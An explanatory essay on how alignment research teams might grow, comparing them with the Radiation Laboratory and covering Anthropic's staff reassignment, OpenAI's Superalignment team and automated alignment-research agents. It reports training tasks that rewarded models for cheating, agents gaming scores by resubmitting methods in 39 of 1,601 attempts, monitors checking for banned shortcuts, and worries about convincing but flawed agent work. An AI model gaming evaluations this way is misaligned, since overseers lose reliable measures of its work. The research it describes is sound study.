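A company can also strengthen its safety work by reassigning people it already employs. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when its security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

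This security work differs from alignment research. The engineers restricted access to the files that contain Anthropic's models, for example, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. These measures make it harder for an outsider to steal a model or for a misbehaving model to reach the internet, but they don't change what the model tries to do.

The move was also temporary. Each team had to meet set criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, and most teams had done so by early summer. Fortune (2026) reported the transfer without this detail, so readers could think that Anthropic had permanently enlarged its security staff by 150.

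Some researchers also moved to security and to safeguards, the systems that detect and block misuse, though Anthropic does not say how many. They came from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, or from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

The company's work on reinforcement learning that spring was closer to alignment. Some of its training tasks rewarded models for cheating, and its staff were creating new tasks faster than they could check them. A person had to decide what to do about each task the automated checks flagged. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems, and rebuilt its review process. Hiring more reviewers might have helped, but reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some warnings.

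The transfer of 150 engineers was larger than the Radiation Laboratory's average monthly gain in 1942, the year it added the most people. The transfer was also easier to manage, because the engineers already knew Anthropic's systems and many of their new colleagues.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The company gave the team four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run many copies of it.

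Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received the resources it was promised. Headcount alone would have been a poor measure of what the team could do, because researchers who train and test large models can do little without computing power.

The Radiation Laboratory kept working after it lost division heads to Los Alamos, partly because DuBridge stayed and had people ready to take over, and partly because its sponsors kept paying for its work. OpenAI's alignment team lost both its leaders after it had apparently gone without much of what it needed.

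OpenAI said at the time that it would spread the work across its other research groups. It still has safety and security teams, and Fortune reported in September 2026 that new monitoring tools alert them within 30 minutes when a model does something concerning. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many of its employees now do alignment research or how it divides the work among teams.

### AI agents as additional researchers

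The Superalignment team's plan continued after the team ended. Leike joined Anthropic and worked on an attempt to automate alignment research, which the company announced in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and used the results to choose what to try next. Wen and colleagues reported that the agents did better than human researchers, and wrote that alignment had "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them."

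A month earlier, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had described an agent that, with little human help, reduced particular faults in language models, including sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who is wrong.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) then tested this approach in August on ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, inventing facts, seeking power, leaking private information and obeying disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small, freely available models.

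For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a way to retrain the model and described it in a short paper. A separate monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result. Each agent posted its results to a shared forum, where the others could read and build on them.

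The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the new training had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test closed half of the gap to 1.0. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed. With three tests, this is the cube root of the product of the three fractions. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on the third would score zero, which discouraged agents from raising the score on one test and neglecting the others.

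According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents had changed the models' behaviour more broadly than just on particular tests.

The forum seems to have helped agents in an experiment on sycophancy, where they closed 23.3 percent of the gap with it and 17.1 percent without it. This fits what DuBridge believed about open exchange between the laboratory's groups, but Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference could be chance.

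They also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, retrain an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was scored on the same kind of simulated conversations it had used to choose its method.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

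Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven faults. For all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

Chen and colleagues warned against treating this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test an idea and improve it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods for each fault. Even if all 150 were equally good, random variation in the tests would put the highest score about two and a half standard deviations above the average. The human participants may not have been the strongest in the field, and they had less to gain from a good result than researchers at a leading company.

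On deception, Anthropic's summary exaggerates the difference between the agents and the human researchers. It compares the agents' best methods, which closed 85 percent of the gap, with the average of six people's proposals, which closed 20 percent. Anthropic also reports in the summary that Claude's best method did 20 percent better than the best human one.

Chen and colleagues estimated that each agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the processors used for training, and they paid the human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's work.

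Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. Human research may still have been necessary, since every run began with a survey of it. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods used a technique that people had already published.

The researchers also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

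Chen and colleagues first published the study on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, which researchers already know how to measure. Much alignment research deals with problems that lack such a measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that on these problems, agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company might then wrongly believe that its next model was safe, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone.

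## Whether alignment teams should grow as the laboratory did

Some people in AI safety want the field to become many times larger, and a few want governments to fund one very large project. Others think the field has too few experienced researchers to absorb so many newcomers. Writers in this debate usually cite the Manhattan Project as a precedent, and some prefer the Apollo programme, but hardly anyone seems to cite the Radiation Laboratory. Any lesson from it for alignment teams is therefore an inference, and holds only where the two kinds of work are alike.

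### The case for fast growth

Resolution, a new non-profit, has one of the most detailed plans for a large alignment organization. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, is starting it with researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a smaller research group. They aim to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, about as many as the Radiation Laboratory had in early 1941.

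One of the founders' main reasons is that they think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within a few years. Separate groups that share ideas only every six months would do so about six times in three years, while people in one building can talk every day. The founders also plan to automate much of their research, which takes engineering that small non-profits struggle to pay for. Much of this engineering is mundane, such as writing tests and building tools that let one model check another's work. A larger organization can also spread the cost of security, which AI companies may insist on before they share their strongest models.

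The founders quickly found money for this. Coefficient Giving confirmed a $160M grant six weeks after the first conversation (Resolution, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*).

*AI safety undervalues founders* considers what it would take to make the whole field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. Its author, who helped the MATS fellowship programme grow, reports that applications from prospective mentors were rising by 120 percent a year and those from prospective fellows by 80 percent. The number of working researchers was rising by only 25 percent a year, which would make the field about six times larger in eight years. Growing tenfold in that time would take 33 percent a year, and growing a hundredfold would take 78 percent. At 78 percent, the field would double every 14 months. The Radiation Laboratory's research staff grew somewhat faster, but had to keep up that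 pace for less than five years. The author admits to a conflict of interest and to offering less evidence than they would like.

Advocates of growth also point to skilled people outside the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* draws on interviews with 18 professionals who were trying to move into AI safety and 7 people who lead or recruit for AI safety organizations. The professionals averaged 15 years of experience in fields such as technology, government and law, and at least three had left secure, well-paid jobs. One organization received 670 applications for one post.

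Older essays argued more simply that too few people had worked on alignment for anyone to know how hard it was. Woods and Ace, in *Two reasons we might be closer to solving alignment*, wanted thousands of people to try. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* described the leading plan as improving existing training methods and then using AI systems to help with the rest. It called this plan "underwhelmingly unambitious" but conceded that it might work.

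### Proposals for a central project

In Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023), a sociologist urged governments to fund an international project more ambitious than the Manhattan Project. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposed that the American government spend several billion dollars. It argued that companies neglect models with no obvious commercial value, so the government should train some itself and learn their capabilities years before they become economical. The Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money, which would pay for 120 training runs at $200 million each, the essay's upper estimate for GPT-4. Companies have since trained much more expensive models, so the same money would now buy a smaller lead.

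The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues for public money because markets are likely to underinvest in experimental research. Its *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a permanent American centre that would be useful whether dangerous AI arrives soon or late. This argument for a central body is more cautious than Resolution's because it doesn't rely on a short timeline.

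Other proposals concern a national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at any intellectual task, rather than to align it. A commission of the US Congress recommended one in 2024. A reply in Lawfare called the Manhattan Project too narrow a model and preferred Apollo, which drew on more of society. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* objects to the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons and argues that the government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that any such project continuously assess how hard alignment is proving. An alignment team inside the project would have plenty of money, but it would probably have to work to the builders' schedule.

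*Manhattan project for aligned AI* argues that such a project could not succeed today, even with very large sums of money. Researchers would first need a fairly small set of concepts and tools to work from, and they and their managers would need to agree on the danger.

The Radiation Laboratory is in one way a better precedent for alignment than Los Alamos, because its work was much more varied. But the laboratory's founders had seen the magnetron produce 10 kilowatts before they hired anyone. Alignment researchers have methods that improve today's models, but they don't know whether any will work on much more capable ones.

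### The case for slower growth

Few people defend slow growth as a goal, though organizations hire and funders give with some caution. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They told him that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, and that an organization can overwhelm its senior staff by growing too quickly. Resolution plans to grow fast but, like many other organizations, is hiring only people who need little supervision. Its founders admit that this may reduce opportunities for younger researchers.

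*AI safety undervalues founders* describes an influential 2022 memo that opposed building a mass movement because it would dilute the field's quality. It also says that some funders deliberately held back young organizations. In response, it argues that training programmes and grants can keep high standards no matter how many people apply, and that a larger field might achieve more even if its average researcher were worse.

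This reply is convincing about applications. One person can read 670 applications in 56 hours at five minutes each, the higher of two estimates that recruiters and applicants gave. The reply is less convincing about the people an organization accepts, because even good recruits take up senior researchers' time. The dilution argument is therefore much stronger for organizations that must train their recruits than for those that can hire people who already know the work.

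A shortage of well-specified problems is another reason to wait. The laboratory's first recruits had three projects, and a British expert gave them a specification for interception. MATS Research found that most technical organizations want "Iterators", who can quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda, but that most expect to need more "Connectors", who open up new lines of research, within two years. If organizations hire mainly Iterators now, the field could grow much larger while working on much the same ideas.

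Those ideas might be wrong. Resolution's founders believe that safety research inside AI companies has already "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. Suppose ten teams each pursue a separate approach with a 10 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. If all ten worked on the same approach, they would have to raise its chance from 10 to 65 percent to do as well. Real approaches share assumptions and tend to fail together, so the benefit of variety is smaller. This argument is more about how the field grows than how fast, but a team in a hurry will find it easier to add people to an existing project.

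### Can groups work on separate parts?

The laboratory could divide a radar among groups partly because the components had fairly clear interfaces. Resolution's founders describe research areas that depend on one another in less clearly defined ways. Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, might show when in training to intervene in a model's behaviour, but not what the behaviour should be. The answer to that might come from scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. One oversight method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. A theorist might prove that honest argument is the best strategy in a debate, but the proof would not help if ordinary training never led a model to that strategy. The oversight researchers therefore need the learning theorists, but neither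 group can yet specify what it will provide to the other.

Inside a company, all the groups change the same model. MATS Research notes that a safety measure has to reduce harmful answers, say, without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Suppose ten groups each develop one change, and any two changes have a 5 percent chance of interfering. Ten changes make 45 pairs, so if the chances are independent, there is only about a 10 percent chance that all ten work together. With three changes, the chance is about 86 percent. By this reasoning, alignment work inside a company is more like work on the aircraft gun turret, where one group's change affected everyone else's, than work on the guns on the English coast.

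A company could test fairly easily whether methods developed separately work together. Chen and colleagues' agents developed separate methods for ten faults, and someone could apply all ten methods to one model and count how many still worked. If nearly all did, groups could safely specialize. If many failed, it would be better to put one group in charge of each model and accept some duplicated work.

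### Are there enough people who share methods and trust?

Alignment has a network somewhat like the cyclotron physicists'. Organizations told MATS Research that the best evidence about a candidate is having worked with them or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that trains, funds and publishes its own researchers outside the usual academic system. In it, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, explains that people who expect AGI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers. Informal publishing lets members of the network learn from each other quickly, but it probably also makes the work harder for outsiders to learn or criticize.

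Well-qualified outsiders struggle to get into AI safety. One senior applicant interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Three organizations said they had trouble judging credentials from outside the field, and five people on the hiring side described questions that tested familiarity with the community more than professional skill. Most of the applicants came to the interviewers through an earlier article about hiring problems, so they may have been unusually frustrated. Employers also had reason to be careful, since one found that candidates with impressive operational résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a less obvious candidate excelled.

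Most of these applicants were not looking for research jobs, so their experience is little evidence of whether many alignment researchers are waiting to join. It does suggest that organizations could find managers and other support staff more easily than they do. The laboratory began with its founders' friends and later recruited much more widely. An alignment organization could probably widen its recruiting for engineers, whose work is easier to check, before trying this with researchers.

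Some employers suggested four-week work trials to MATS Research. These would let employers assess four or five times as many candidates as three-month fellowships do. If an employer used the trials to hire equal numbers of outsiders and former fellows, and reviewers later judged their work without knowing which group each person came from, the results would show whether the field's own network is the best place to find hires.

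### Can leaders tell within weeks whether an approach works?

For some problems, alignment teams can grow as the laboratory did. When a model flatters users or invents facts, researchers can retrain it and score the result the same day, as Chen and colleagues' agents did. That is close to how quickly a physicist on the roof learned whether his radar could detect a plane.

Tests like these cannot show whether a model will behave well where researchers cannot easily control it, such as on long tasks in the outside world. Resolution's founders think the key to automating alignment research is telling real progress from apparent progress. They plan to check ideas with both theory and experiments, hoping each will catch errors the other misses.

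Suppose a team has 1,000 ideas, of which 50 are right, and that all the right ones and a fifth of the wrong ones pass an experiment. That leaves 50 right ideas and 190 wrong ones, so about 21 percent of the remaining ideas are right. If all the right ideas and, independently, a fifth of the remaining wrong ones then pass a theoretical check, 38 wrong ideas are left, and the share that are right rises to 57 percent. But if the wrong ideas that pass the experiment also pass the theoretical check, the second check removes nothing. The founders acknowledge that their proofs will concern simplified cases, so even a formal proof won't bring full confidence.

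The groups that built the laboratory's bombing radar cooperated well, yet crews could not bomb accurately with it. An alignment team could likewise grow smoothly, pass all its own tests and still fail to achieve its purpose.

Teams could learn how far to trust their early results by writing down how well they expect each method to work on the next generation of models, before those models exist, and checking once they do. This would take months. If the early scores predicted the later ones well, leaders could rely on them to decide which groups to expand.

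### Who sets priorities among competing companies?

At the Radiation Laboratory, one committee ranked projects and one agency paid for nearly all of them. Many alignment researchers work for competing companies, each of which decides what its own people study.

*OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report from September that the three companies had been working together for several weeks. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), they hope to start a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Common standards would specify what each company's models have to achieve, but not which company should work on which unsolved problem.

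Rival companies also fund research together. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business all back the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which supports researchers elsewhere. A joint laboratory would go further, and Britain is setting one up for biosecurity rather than alignment. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* describes an independent non-profit with £100 million from the government. OpenAI and Anthropic are each contributing £100 million in credits for their models, and Google DeepMind is lending its biosecurity experts.

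An alignment laboratory on this pattern could choose its own priorities, but it would depend on the companies whose models it might have to criticize. Resolution's founders chose not to join an AI company partly because, if they find only obstacles, "it is easier to be loud from the outside." The Institute for Progress would give government a role only if automated AI research crossed a set danger threshold. Incentives would then move computing power and skilled people away from the risky work, in some cases to work on making it safer.

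The clearest sign of shared priorities would be a company postponing its own project because a joint body had ranked another company's higher. The laboratory's groups routinely had to accept such decisions. No AI company is known to have accepted one for alignment research.

### Do AI agents ease the shortage of mentors?

Agents can already do some of the work of junior researchers, so a senior researcher might achieve more without teaching anyone. But MATS Research heard that experienced engineers get much better results from AI tools than beginners do. Beginners often accept badly designed code that an experienced engineer would notice, and somebody later has to rewrite it. Organizations expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people with the judgement to direct agents.

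This suggests that agents move the limit from teaching to checking. If a senior researcher has 20 hours a week to spare and each junior needs four of them, the researcher can supervise five juniors. If an agent produces ten results a week and each takes an hour to check, the same researcher can keep up with two agents. If an automatic check reliably dealt with nine results in ten, the researcher could keep up with twenty. The number of agents a researcher can supervise therefore depends mainly on how good the automatic check is, which varies greatly between problems. Automatic checks work well for code that either runs or doesn't, but Resolution's founders expect some mistakes to be very hard to catch in research that relies on judgement.

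Agents could also make the shortage worse in the long run. People learn to check agents' work through years of practice and close mentoring, and juniors will get less of both if organizations stop hiring them. To see whether agents are helping, an organization could record how many hours its senior staff spend on each result that later survives an independent check. If the hours per result fall as it adds agents, the shortage has eased.

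### From 30 people to 300 in two years

To grow from 30 people to 300 in two years, an alignment team would have to double every seven months, faster than the laboratory's research staff did. Even if nobody left, about two-thirds of the team at the end of each year would have joined during that year. This example is an inference from the laboratory's history, and its numbers are only illustrative.

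An alignment team growing as the laboratory did would have to hire leaders first. Suppose ten people on a team of 30 can supervise others, each can train three newcomers every six months, and the newcomers can then work alone but not yet supervise. The ten could train four groups of 30 in two years, bringing the team to only 150 people. If the team instead spent the first six months hiring 20 people who could already supervise, it would have 50 people, including 30 supervisors. They could take in 90 newcomers every six months, bringing the team to 320 by the end of the second year. If people left at the laboratory's rate, about a quarter a year, the team would also lose supervisors, so each intake would be smaller than the last. The team would then reach no more than about 235 people, unless some of the early recruits also became supervisors.

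Finding the twenty leaders is the main obstacle. DuBridge, Bainbridge and Bacher had not worked on radar before 1940, so hiring them increased the number of people in the field. An alignment team would get most of its leaders from other alignment teams, so the field would gain much less than the team did. Resolution's founders recognize that they may contribute to the shortage of leaders. An alignment team could reduce the problem by hiring people who have run research groups in nearby subjects, such as machine learning or computer security, and pairing each with someone who knows alignment.

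| Laboratory practice | Use in the team of 300 | Does it depend on something alignment lacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose leaders first, then build groups around them | Hire twenty supervisors before any juniors | Yes, a supply of leaders from outside the field |
| Component groups | Groups for tests, oversight methods and research software | Partly, since only some of the parts have clear interfaces |
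| Systems groups | One group for each kind of model, with a named person responsible for the result | No, if developers give access to their models |
| Weekly committee of division heads | Settle competing requests for people and computing power | Partly, since it can rank approaches only if early results mean something |
| Staff posted with users | Researchers who sit with the people training and using the models | Yes, users who share a common purpose |

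The team should probably begin with the component groups whose work is easiest to define. A testing group, for example, could promise to score any model within a day and to estimate how often the score is wrong. Other groups could use the scores without knowing how the test worked. The systems groups would try methods from the component groups together on one kind of model, such as an agent that writes software, and would be the first to discover when two methods interfere.

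The weekly committee can share out computing power without any special conditions. Choosing between research approaches is harder, because the committee would have no evidence as clear as an echo from an aircraft. Resolution plans to have a handful of research directors report to Irving, each with substantial autonomy over their area, including hiring. This makes the research somewhat less coherent, but one mistaken judgement at the top is less likely to mislead all 300 people. The committee could follow the same principle by guaranteeing each approach a minimum share of people and computing power, and ranking only requests for more.

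Posting staff with users would be hardest. The British Branch could tell Cambridge nearly everything it learned at the airfields, because everyone was on the same side. A researcher posted at one AI company would learn things the company didn't want its rivals to know, and couldn't freely share them with a colleague posted at another. The team might have to settle for working closely with one developer, or get several to agree in advance on which kinds of failure the team's staff may report.

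The team could also grow in stages, so it wouldn't have to resolve all of this before hiring anyone. Coefficient Giving made $52 million of Resolution's $160 million depend on a combination of successful hiring and the need for computing power. A better condition for the team of 300 would be that its earlier results had held up on newer models. If they had not, or if its supervisors no longer had time to check new work properly, the team should stop hiring until that changed.
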